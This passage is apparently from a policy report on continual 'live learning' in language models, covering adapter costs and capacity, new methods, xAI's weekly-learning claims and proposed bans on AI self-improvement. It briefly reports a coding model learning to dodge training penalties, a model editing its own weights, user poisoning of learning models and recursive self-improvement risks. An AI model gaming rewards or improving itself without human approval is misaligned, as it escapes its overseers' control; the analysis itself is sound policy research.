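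Adapters are harder to serve on larger models, which run across several GPUs that must exchange results. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) notes that vLLM's default method repeats part of every adapter's memory and computation on each GPU, a significant drawback when there are many adapters or large ones. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters* found that large adapters also slow down other users' requests with smaller adapters in the same batch, and that operators have to accept fewer requests to keep response times within their targets.

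A reasonable estimate is that serving many different adapters costs between 5% more and a little over twice as much as serving a few, and good software keeps the cost near the lower end. As a rough check, in 2024 OpenAI charged 1.5 times its normal price to run a customer's fine-tuned GPT-4o and twice the normal price for the smaller GPT-4o mini. These prices include profit, though, and OpenAI has not published how it serves these models.

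### How much an adapter can learn

If adapters learned much less than full training, providers might need a full copy of the model for each user. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models, using adapters of rank 1 to 512. In supervised training, adapters learned as well as full training on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the dataset held more information than the adapter could store.

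In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward signal, even rank-1 adapters matched full training. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the rewards contain. In one mathematics experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), the run yields about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter on the 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million weights to store them. A thumbs-up or an accepted edit contains similarly little information.

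Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured storage directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorise random token sequences, which a model can't guess from its knowledge of language. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per weight, compared with 3.95 for full training of the same small model. At equal size, adapters on the attention layers stored about a third less than adapters on the layers between them.

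At those rates, the 84-million-weight adapter could hold between 170 and 285 million bits. Someone who types 2,000 tokens a day produces 730,000 a year. Tan and colleagues' random text carried 11 bits per token, a generous estimate for ordinary writing. At that rate, a year of typing is about 8 million bits, and a single adapter could in principle hold 20 years of it. But a law firm with a billion words of documents couldn't fit them in one adapter, even at one bit per word.

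This measures how much the adapters can memorize, but a model that can recite a client's contract may still reason badly about it. The adapters were also attached to models with at most 1.5 billion weights and needed thousands of training steps.

A bigger doubt is whether adapters can learn one thing after another. Thinking Machines Lab trained each adapter on one dataset in a single run, whereas a user's adapter would have to learn from tax questions in April and holiday plans in June. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, report that adapters often do worse than full fine-tuning in such settings and forget a substantial amount. They suspect that adapters, especially high-rank ones, often don't use all their capacity, and they propose training methods to use more of it.

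*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more favourable result under some conditions. In its mathematical model, an adapter preserved more of an earlier task than full training did, because the original weights stayed fixed. But if the network had already specialised in the earlier task, the adapter reused the specialised parts and forgot just as much. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since the outcome seems to depend on how the adapter is configured and what the network learned first. If the common model underneath is frozen, the provider can also undo any forgetting by deleting the adapter, which recovers everything the original model knew.

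Adapters probably have enough capacity to learn a person's preferences, and in Kleine Buening and colleagues' work, simulated users needed only about 50 exchanges to shape a model's style. It is still unclear whether an adapter could keep learning for years without losing what it learned earlier.

### A shared model or separate ones

The table applies the worked example to four ways of learning from 1.2 billion users. The figures in the second row hold if every user belongs to an organisation of 500 people.

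| Arrangement | Storage for weights | Versions in use | Who is exposed to one user's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared live model | 140 GB | 1 | Everyone |
| One adapter per organisation | 0.4 petabytes | 2.4 million | Colleagues |
| One adapter per user | 200 petabytes | 1.2 billion | That user |
| One full copy per user | 168 exabytes | 1.2 billion | That user |

Serving cost gives a developer almost no reason to avoid a live model that all users share. Requests from all users can still be batched together, and the only extra expenses are training the model and sending 140 GB of updated weights to each group of GPUs that runs it. Cursor updated a shared model every five hours. A shared model also learns faster, because one person's correction helps everyone. The main risk is that a poisoned or private conversation can affect every user's answers.

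Training a model on rewards should expose less private information than training it to imitate users' words, and Tan and colleagues' results support this. They planted two-digit secrets in the training data for a simple arithmetic task. An adapter that learned to copy the correct answers stored 92% of the secret information. One that learned from rewards for its own attempts stored none, because it rarely produced the secrets by chance and so was never rewarded for them. But this small experiment is weak evidence about longer secrets that a user's prompt already contains.

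Separate adapters contain the damage, but the provider pays more to run them and has many more versions to test.

Cost still strongly deters providers from giving each free user a separate adapter. A provider would have to load, train and run an adapter for someone who asks three questions a week, and would learn little from so few questions. Memory features provide some of the same benefit without any training, though Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (2026) reports that the start-up First Person Labs believes models can become more personalised than these features allow.

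Cost is less of a deterrent for individuals who pay for heavy use. A programmer who keeps a coding agent busy all day spreads the cost of loading and training an adapter over many thousands of tokens, and may be willing to pay 50% more for an assistant that stops repeating the same mistakes. But frequent updates would force the provider to reprocess the most text in long sessions, so it would probably train overnight instead of after each message.

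Adapters make the most sense for organisations. When five hundred colleagues share one adapter, their requests often fall in the same batch, and what one of them teaches it helps the others. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes Engram, a company founded in 2025 that trains models on each customer's information and is aiming its first product at large shared workspaces. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company the way a long-serving employee would.

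A customer with enough steady traffic to fill its own batches could run a private copy of the whole model at close to the public model's cost per token. Baseten (2025), which sells computing for running models, has explored continuously merging a stream of rank-1 adapters into a model on the same GPUs that serve it. This would give one customer a model that keeps learning, without the extra computation of running a separate adapter, but that customer would have to supply all the traffic.

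These judgments could change at the scale of frontier models. Published tests with thousands of adapters used models of 7 and 13 billion weights, and Sheng and colleagues' test on a 70-billion-weight model used only ten adapters. Thinking Machines Lab says that leading models have more than a trillion weights. An adapter 1% the size of such a model would take up 20 GB, so a batch of 100 users would need two terabytes of GPU memory for adapters alone. Low-rank adapters on selected matrices would be far smaller, but nobody outside the large developers appears to have measured how quickly a frontier model runs with a different adapter for every user.

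## Caution, missing technique or lack of need

Poisoning, flattery, outdated safety tests, erasure requests and serving costs are reasons not to release a system that learns live from its users. But they explain why the weights in ChatGPT and Claude are frozen only if OpenAI and Anthropic have such a system. The companies may instead lack a method that works at the scale of their products, or they may have concluded that stored notes and frequent new versions give customers most of the benefit of live learning.

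If caution is the main obstacle, live learning could reach hundreds of millions of people soon after one large company decided to allow it, but if the technique is missing, that decision would have no effect until researchers developed one. The explanations can also reinforce each other, since a company that gets most of the benefit from notes has less reason to accept the risks or pay for the research.

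### What developers have said about caution

The best argument for caution is that live learning would remove the separation between training and deployment. Aubakirova and Bornstein describe this separation as a boundary for safety, auditing and governance as well as an engineering convenience. Without it, poisoned data, weakening refusals and private information in the weights would all become problems at the same time.

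Frontier developers do delay valuable work for safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a post on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model. It will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on later models during the first 14 days after training.

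This makes caution about live learning plausible, but it also shows that Anthropic announces its safety delays. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it is withholding a working live-learning system. Secrecy about research could explain this, although a company that withheld such a product for safety would have a reason to publicize the decision.

Developers' public statements address related questions. OpenAI keeps frontier models off the live internet during research because it is less sure at that stage how they will behave. Meta's researchers described the hostile users that a chatbot learning from the public must withstand. Neither company was explaining why a model like GPT-6 Astra doesn't learn from its conversations.

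Most of that explanation comes from people outside the companies. A typical version, from the publication Transformer, is that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would make it forget its original training. This is a good reason not to update models naively, but it is a journalist's reasoning about the technology and doesn't report how any company reached its decision.

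### What the newest methods can do

Researchers have tried for decades to let neural networks learn new things without losing old ones. One older approach, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Aubakirova and Bornstein call this kind of method brittle at scale. More recently, Google researchers have tried building continual learning into the model's design.

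Their Titans design, first published in December 2024, leaves the main model frozen and adds a small memory module that changes its own weights as it reads. The module learns to associate one piece of information with another. When new text arrives, the software measures how wrong the module's prediction was, and a more surprising text causes a larger change. In simplified form:

M_new = (1 − α) × M_old − η × ∇ℓ

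M stands for the module's weights and ℓ for its error on the new text. ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error would grow fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error, and η sets the size of the step. α is the share of the old memory that the module forgets at each update. If α stayed at 0.01 and nothing renewed a particular memory, about 37% of it would remain after 100 updates. Titans adjusts α as it reads, so it can keep some things longer than others.

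Titans confines forgetting to a module where the loss does less harm, because the main model's grammar and general knowledge stay intact. In this report's terms, it is a form of test-time training. It would become live learning only if the provider kept a user's module after the session ended, and then only for that user.

Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, spreads the changes over layers that update at different speeds. Fast layers update after every short stretch of text, while slow layers collect a signal over a much longer stretch before updating. Suppose a fast layer updates every 100 tokens and a slow one every 10,000. An odd 100-token message would determine an entire fast-layer update but supply only 1% of the text behind the slow layer's next update. The slow layers should therefore learn mainly what keeps recurring.

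In one of the Google team's tests, a Llama model with 8 billion weights had to learn to translate two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material in its input. An ordinary model lost much of its ability to translate the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of memory, the model translated almost as well as if it had learned only one.

That result is encouraging, but the models were small. The largest Titans model tested had 760 million weights, and the largest version of HOPE, which the Google team built from scratch on Nested Learning, had 1.3 billion. The roboticist Chris Paxton, quoted in Transformer, compared those sizes with an estimated trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and thought HOPE "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". If the estimate is right, Gemini is more than 700 times the size of the largest HOPE.

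Bing Liu raised a more basic objection, telling Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning was not new and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to give the model neatly packaged data and work out which parts to update and when. In his view, a system that learned as a person does would have to gather its own training data from whatever happened to it, work out what problem it was facing, and fit new knowledge in with the old. Google tested how well HOPE kept memories, not whether it could pick up new skills in real use. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, who led the work, whether it was enough for continual learning, he said it might be but he doubted it.

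Besides forgetting, Aubakirova and Bornstein point out that when training changes a fact, the change often doesn't spread to the fact's consequences. A model that has learned the name of a company's new chief executive may still give the old name when asked who signs the accounts. They also note that weights mix lasting rules with temporary facts, so updating one can corrupt the other.

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology addressed the problem of consequences with a method called Synapse, which Inc. Russia described in November 2026. They invented a world of elections, disasters and sporting events set between 2030 and 2035, so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data. A second language model wrote news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about these events, and the researchers trained existing models on them.

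Gemma 3 reached 79% accuracy, compared with 54% for a rival method, and Llama 3.1 reached 74%, compared with 63%. The advantage was largest on questions that required linking several events. But searching a database sometimes worked better than the updated models for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. The researchers have not tested whether Synapse can keep up with real news.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an even newer experiment, in which researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit them, with ordinary training tools switched off. Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edits in five of the eight main sessions, and smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves. Each session began from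 the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show gains building on one another. Nobody appears to have replicated it.

The strongest evidence against the view that developers lack the technique is Cursor's report that it updated all of Composer's weights every five hours. A method therefore exists for a coding tool with quick feedback and a small set of tasks. Developers still seem to lack a way for a general model to keep learning for months from whatever people type without losing skills or weakening its refusals.

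### Grok 4.20 and the claim of weekly learning

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would be an important exception if its chatbot learned from users as often as its admirers claim. Grok 4.20 entered public testing on 17 February 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week from real-world use. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) attributes the idea to Musk and contrasts it with earlier versions of Grok, which didn't change after release. In its account, Musk described the mechanism as a way to keep improving the model without a full retraining cycle. Aigazine lists four steps in each cycle (deploy, collect, learn and validate), with an A/B test before each release.

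These are minor websites, and xAI's own documents support less than the sites report. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes an ordinary training sequence, first on a large body of data, then on specific knowledge and skills, and then on examples and reward signals. The company used some data from its running products to teach the model what to refuse. It reports most test results for "the final deployed checkpoint", and gave outside testers an earlier snapshot. Weekly learning doesn't appear in the card. If xAI did keep updating the model every week, the card's results would have described an old version by the middle of April.

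The service for software developers looks even more conventional. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) lists versions of Grok 4.20 with "0309" in their names, apparently a date. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), published under the company's new name, list the launch of Grok 4.20 on 10 March but no weekly updates to it. Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September.

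User data does go into these versions. According to xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company may train on people's interactions with Grok, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. It made Grok 4.6 by training the Grok 4.5 checkpoint further, partly on anonymised records of people's work in Cursor, according to its *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*.

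xAI's documents therefore establish periodic retraining on user data, with new versions five or six weeks apart in the summer of 2026. They don't establish weekly changes to the weights. The consumer app may have changed more often than the developer service, and a weekly "upgrade" could also consist of new instructions or tools. Even the cycle that Aigazine describes would be periodic retraining on a short schedule, provided that xAI's staff looked at each A/B test and could refuse to release the new version.

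The episode is some evidence that caution is not the whole explanation, because a company that was happy to have people believe its model learned every week still went on to release numbered versions like other developers.

### Notes and longer contexts as a substitute

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, has argued that developers can do without continual learning. Transformer quotes him calling it the ultimate "nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers find irresistible whether or not anyone needs the answer. He thinks "all we need to do is keep scaling systems", and the result will be indistinguishable from the way people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the world even if they never gained this ability.

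Simple arithmetic supports Lambert's case. Several developers offer models that can take in one to two million tokens. Suppose a model has room for one million, keeps half of that free for the task, and adds 2,000 tokens of notes a day. It could go 250 days before the notes filled their half. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the new one could read the old notes and shorten them. An adapter doesn't transfer so easily, because the developer trained it to fit one set of weights. xAI went from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7 in 75 days, so a customer's adapter might have needed retraining twice.

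The persistent agents that large companies introduced in 2026 follow this approach. Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, compares three of them:

- OpenAI's Dots, announced on 29 September, each have a cloud computer and a browser. They can connect to more than 4,000 applications and keep working on a project after the user leaves.
- Meta's Muse runs on its own virtual machine and can use details from earlier conversations in later tasks.
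- Google's Gemini Spark works in the background across Gmail, Docs and Sheets, following the user's standing instructions.

None of the descriptions mentions a change to the weights. The agents retain context, files and instructions, and Google's related Skills feature consists of reusable instructions that can include reference documents. Claude Code's "auto memory", which according to Hornstein takes notes on users' preferences and feedback, also appears to leave the weights unchanged. The companies could still train later models on what happens in these sessions. But if one of the agents updated its own weights for each customer, its maker would probably advertise it.

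Notes have limits that storage calculations don't capture. Aubakirova and Bornstein write that agents often fail after 20 to 100 steps because their context fills up and they lose track of the task. Large developers are responding with models designed for far longer inputs and hope to reach about 20,000 steps, again without changing the weights in use. The two investors also think people want competence more than recall. An assistant that finds last month's reply to a supplier is less useful than one that can work out how its user would answer a new kind of complaint.

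Start-ups see a business in that gap. Devotion AI Labs, which confirmed its founding team on 2 December 2026, aims to capture employees' unwritten expertise. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) says that companies have to guide their AI models repeatedly, like new employees. It cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of executives said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings. A shortage of local knowledge could explain those figures, but so could many other things, including slow reorganisation and the use of AI on tasks that never mattered much to profits.

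Even Devotion, a company founded to fix the lack of continual learning, is trying to do so without updating the frontier model's weights. It is developing a separate model that learns how an organisation works and improves prompts before they reach the frontier model. Mark Girolami, Devotion's chief scientist, regards the lack of continual learning as mainly a matter of how companies design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily a fundamental limit of the architecture. He has an interest in that view, since Devotion sells a way round the problem.

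Lambert also thinks live learning could be harmful. Transformer compares it with social media feeds that adapt to each person in real time, and quotes his warning that a fast, personal feedback loop into a company's AI system could lead to dystopian outcomes. Given companies' current incentives, he would rather they did not offer it to the public. It is easy to believe both that live learning is unnecessary and that it is dangerous, which makes it harder to tell which belief drives a company's decisions.

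### The forecasts of 2025

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that researchers would not solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that it was a serious obstacle. Amodei was more hopeful, saying in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which collects these statements, also cites Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who estimated that the field was three to five big papers away.

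By early December 2026, companies had shipped memory features and persistent agents, and Cursor had shipped a coding model that learned from its users every few hours. General models were still released as separate versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon among the latest. Tech.eu wrote in December that the reasoning models businesses use do not learn continuously from a firm's own knowledge.

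Douglas's forecast has only a few weeks left, and it looks wrong if he meant learning that changes the model's weights. If he would accept an agent that keeps good notes for months, he could claim to have been roughly right, because "satisfying" is a vague word. Amodei gave no date and was talking about how hard the problem is, so nothing that has happened refutes him. But 16 months later, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the evidence he mentioned or released a product based on it.

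The forecasts are weak evidence of motives. Anthropic could have failed to turn a promising result into a reliable method, found that notes were enough, or developed a reliable method and decided not to release it. Amodei and Douglas knew about unpublished research, so their optimism deserves some attention, but they also worked for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress.

### How to tell the explanations apart

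The best explanation probably depends on the kind of live learning. OpenAI and Anthropic could try Cursor's method on their own coding tools, so caution, or doubt that the gains would be worth the trouble, fits better there than a missing technique. For a general chatbot that has to keep learning for years, the published methods are too small in scale and too little tested for caution to be the only explanation. Notes already work for remembering that someone writes in Python or dislikes long answers, which suggests a lack of need in that case.

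Some future observations would make this clearer:

| Observation | What it would suggest | What was public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uses live learning on its own staff's work but not on customers' | Caution | Nothing either way |
| A developer switches it on soon after the law or its safety rules change, without new research | Caution | No known case |
| Researchers keep a frontier-sized model learning for months without losing skills or refusals | The technique now exists | Google's tests of Nested Learning used models of up to 8 billion weights |
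| People who run downloadable models adopt live learning widely | The technique exists and people want it | Research trials, but no popular product |
| Customers prefer a model that learns in its weights to the same model with good notes | Notes are not enough | Start-ups betting on it, but no published comparison |

The most informative evidence would be whether a developer uses live learning with its own staff. Employees are much less likely than the public to poison their company's model, and the company can control what data they put in. If Anthropic let a model learn live from its engineers' coding sessions but kept the public version frozen, the most likely explanation would be that the method worked but the company didn't trust the conditions of public use. If it didn't use live learning even with its engineers, a missing technique or a lack of need would be more likely.

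Downloadable models offer weaker evidence, but anyone can check it. Someone who runs Llama or Qwen at home can update the model's weights after every conversation without a safety review or a lawyer's approval. Few people seem to do so, which suggests that developers' caution isn't the only obstacle. But a home user has only one person's conversations to learn from, and a method that fails on a few hundred chats might work on the hundreds of millions that OpenAI receives.

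## What bans on self-modifying AI ask for and how far company practice matches

ChatGPT and Claude have frozen weights, but no law requires OpenAI and Anthropic to keep them that way. Several groups want governments to forbid AI systems from improving themselves. They worry less about chatbots that learn from their users than about recursive self-improvement, which *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes as one AI system designing a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. Live learning might or might not contribute to that process, so whether a ban would cover it depends on the wording.

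### What three proposals restrict

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. One red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...", which includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists among the signatories Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for their research on neural networks.

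The signatories wanted to rule out any gain in ability that happens without people, whether it comes from new weights, new code or a newly built model. They didn't mention weights or training specifically. Read literally, their statement also requires more than human approval, since a manager who clicks "approve" on a finished model hasn't assisted in improving it. And because no system should be "able" to improve itself alone, a model could cross the line by having the skill, even if nobody let it use that skill. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests or mathematical proofs that their systems would stay within the limits.

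ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 as a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The detailed rule, quoted by the blogger starship006 (2024), would bar AI systems from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". Programmers could still let an AI tool correct typos or write trivial functions, but they could not have a language model train itself by optimising its own weights. The rule targets AI-led research and development, so people could go on improving models themselves, within the plan's other limits.

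ControlAI's later briefs for governments leave out the "major role" test and the exemption for typos, so a strict official could apply their bans to almost any programmer who uses an AI tool to work on an AI system. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* states that "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems", and would apply this rule even to models too small to need a licence. A regulator could withdraw an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it. *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, explains that the rule is meant to prevent runaway development that people can't control. *The Direct Institutional Plan* also lists automated AI research among the things countries should prohibit while working towards a treaty.

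The third proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it under present conditions. The website of a book by two of them hosts If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It regulates weight changes directly, since its definition of a training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including fine-tuning and training on a reward signal. The limits depend on how much arithmetic a run takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

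- The treaty would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ that further trains an existing model.
- Governments would have to report runs above 10²² FLOP to a new international agency before they started, hand over the training code and give its staff supervised access to the data.
- Developers could carry out smaller runs without telling the agency.

A separate article of the treaty restricts research that would make frontier models more capable or cheaper to develop. The agency would ban some of this research and only monitor the rest. The restrictions apply whether a person or an AI system does the research. Prompting and other methods that don't change a trained model's weights fall outside this article. The drafters call the treaty an illustration and its numbers guesses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,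 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's governance team proposes a similar agreement led by the United States and China, and concedes that the political will for it does not exist yet.

### Six practices under each text

The table applies each proposal as written, using the more detailed version of ControlAI's rule.

| Practice | Beijing statement | *A Narrow Path* | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
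| Frozen model with memory | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Periodic retraining | Complies, because people run it and approve each version | Unclear, because AI systems may do much of the work | Breaches above 10²³ FLOP |
| Cursor's five-hour loop | Unclear, because people may have approved only the process | Unclear, because the model learns from its own outputs | Unclear, because many small updates may count as one run |
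| Per-user adapters | Unclear, because the text doesn't specify whose approval counts | Unclear, because the model learns from its own outputs | Complies if each adapter counts separately |
| Agents that rewrite their own instructions | Breaches if the agent improves and nobody approved the edits | Unclear, because the weights stay the same | Complies |
| AI systems doing much of a laboratory's research | Complies while people approve and assist | Breaches | Banned or monitored if the research improves frontier models |

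Only the frozen model with memory clearly complies with all three. Even then, the treaty's drafters assume that companies will stop training larger models, and would at most let them keep using existing ones. Periodic retraining, which frontier developers treat as the cautious choice, could use enough compute to breach the treaty. ControlAI would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's threshold for a ban.

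Cursor's loop shows how much depends on what counts as "approval". Its staff chose the reward and the tests, and they stepped in when Composer learned to dodge penalties, so people certainly assisted. Nobody outside Cursor knows whether a person also approves each checkpoint. If approving the process is enough, a company could sign off once on a loop that runs for years. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included several safety researchers from China and the West, took up the Beijing red line a year later and found the criteria for meaningful approval still unclear.

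ControlAI's rule is also hard to apply to the same loop because it is debatable whether this counts as a language model training itself. Composer does no research on itself, and people designed the ordinary training program that adjusts its weights according to users' reactions. But the program trains on Composer's own suggestions. The method by Kleine Buening and colleagues comes closer to self-training, since the model's own probabilities, recalculated after a user complains, determine what it learns.

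Under the treaty, the answer turns on arithmetic. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out the changes. Suppose a coding model uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 5 billion tokens in every five-hour cycle:

6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is under a third of the amount that a government would have to report. After 34 updates, or about a week, the total would pass 10²³, the level at which further training of an existing model becomes illegal. Article IV sets these limits but has no clause for adding up a series of small runs, so a company and an inspector could disagree about whether the 34 updates were separate permitted runs or one banned run. Another article does forbid owners from splitting up their chips to escape monitoring.

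If the agency treated the loop as one long training run, the company would have to give it access to the training data before starting, when users hadn't yet typed most of that data. Under the proposal, the agency can approve small changes to a training procedure in advance. It could stretch this power to cover a steady stream of new conversations, but it would then be approving a process, much as Cursor does.

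Per-user adapters make the counting problem more extreme. Suppose a shared model has 70 billion weights and each user's adapter trains on 10,000 tokens a day. If each token takes as much compute as it would in full training, one adapter uses about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a day, less than one two-millionth of the reporting level. With 1.2 billion users, the provider would use about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, fifty times the limit for further training. If each adapter belongs to a separate AI, the provider is doing a very large number of runs that are each too small to report. If they all belong to one AI, the provider breaks the treaty within the first day. The draft supports either reading, though the first seems more natural because one user's adapter does nothing for anyone else. The agency's director-general could also change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after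 thirty days unless the agency's council approved it.

The proposals differ most over agents that rewrite their own instructions. An agent that edits its notes until it does a job better has improved itself in the ordinary sense, and the Beijing signatories made no exception for agents whose weights stay fixed. The treaty would allow such editing because it involves no training run and the research rules exempt prompting. The definition of live learning at the start of this report also excludes these agents. That makes sense when the question is whether someone can inspect and undo a change, but the Beijing signatories were asking whether an AI system can get more powerful without anyone deciding that it should, and a readable file of instructions helps with that only if somebody reads it.

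### When AI systems do the research

Andrej Karpathy's experiment with an AI agent in March 2026 is a useful test because it involved no live learning. He left the agent to work for two days on training a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. When Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model, its training sped up by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the same system overnight on a model for his company's data, and said it ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%.

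The agent's own weights stayed the same. The experiment looks acceptable under the Beijing statement, because Karpathy started it and the models it produced were presumably much weaker than the agent. It looks like a breach of ControlAI's rule, because the agent did most of the research. The treaty would restrict it because it made AI development more efficient, and would equally restrict a student who found the same 20 changes by hand. The compute limits would not help catch it, because the experiments were small. When *A Narrow Path* came out, one reader likewise argued that monitoring large data centres does little to block better algorithms.

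The experiment also supports an objection from starship006, who doubted that anyone could separate "major" from "minor" contributions. The blogger's example was a function that searches for better training settings, which a programmer might well call trivial. Karpathy's agent spent two days making changes of roughly this sort, and together they produced a result that would please a research team. Responding to a similar complaint, ControlAI said its rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than code written by people. Another reader correctly pointed out that this describes ChatGPT. It also describes Claude, Composer and almost every other useful AI system on the market, so the exemption spares ordinary software but does little for anyone working on language models.

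Research at the frontier developers is a much bigger case. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, but the exact figure is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. ControlAI's rule would forbid this work even if the true share were half as large. The Beijing statement probably would not, if Anthropic's staff do approve and assist, but it is harder for outsiders to judge the supervision of a quarter of a laboratory's research than a decision to release a model.

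Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds for when this becomes dangerous. A laboratory reaches the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when AI agents, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, could within about a year improve AI systems until they could cause tens of millions of deaths. The agents would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Anthropic's 26% doesn't show whether it has reached the first threshold, because a company could lose a lot of productivity without Claude even if people still led most projects. Instead of a ban at these thresholds, Clymer and colleagues want developers, by the time they reach them, to understand how their AI systems are trained and tested, detect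 agents that misuse computing power, tell their governments about new dangers and protect their software from theft.

Clymer and colleagues describe two routes to rapid improvement, but they call both speculative and are highly uncertain whether either would work. One has something in common with live learning. A model generates its own training data, trains on it, gets better at generating data, and repeats. A chatbot that learns from people's corrections can't accelerate this way because it has to wait for people to correct it. But an agent that works alone for days and trains on records of its own successes depends on people much less.

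Companies can restrict other people's use of AI for research more easily than their own. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard for anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement. The laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else gets access to it. The best model would then never help to build a better one. Howard doesn't favour slowing down, and made the proposal to criticise Anthropic for doing the reverse. According to Willison, when Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to quietly make the model less useful for some kinds of AI development by altering prompts, steering the model's internal activity or adding small adapter-style weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic dropped the plan after widespread objections, and had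 never proposed a similar restriction on itself.

### Would a narrow ban change anything?

A much narrower rule than any of the three would bar developers from changing a deployed model's weights in response to how people use it, unless a person examines each new version and decides to release it.

A rule like this would require almost no change to the general chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are already released as separate versions. The same is true of xAI, if its own documents are more accurate than the websites that say Grok learns weekly. Cursor would have to slow down or have someone examine nearly five checkpoints a day. The best argument that the rule would add little is that the largest developers would have to change so little. It would not have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's staff examined that version and released it, and it would not keep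 poisoned conversations out of periodic retraining. A company under pressure could also have someone approve every checkpoint without examining it.

starship006 predicted that laboratories would fight hard against a ban on AI improving AI, because it would hinder the research that is their main business. Live learning on a general chatbot isn't any company's main business yet, so a ban on it would disrupt little. Governments that want such a ban will find it easier to pass now than after a company has built a product around constant updates and has customers who would lose it.

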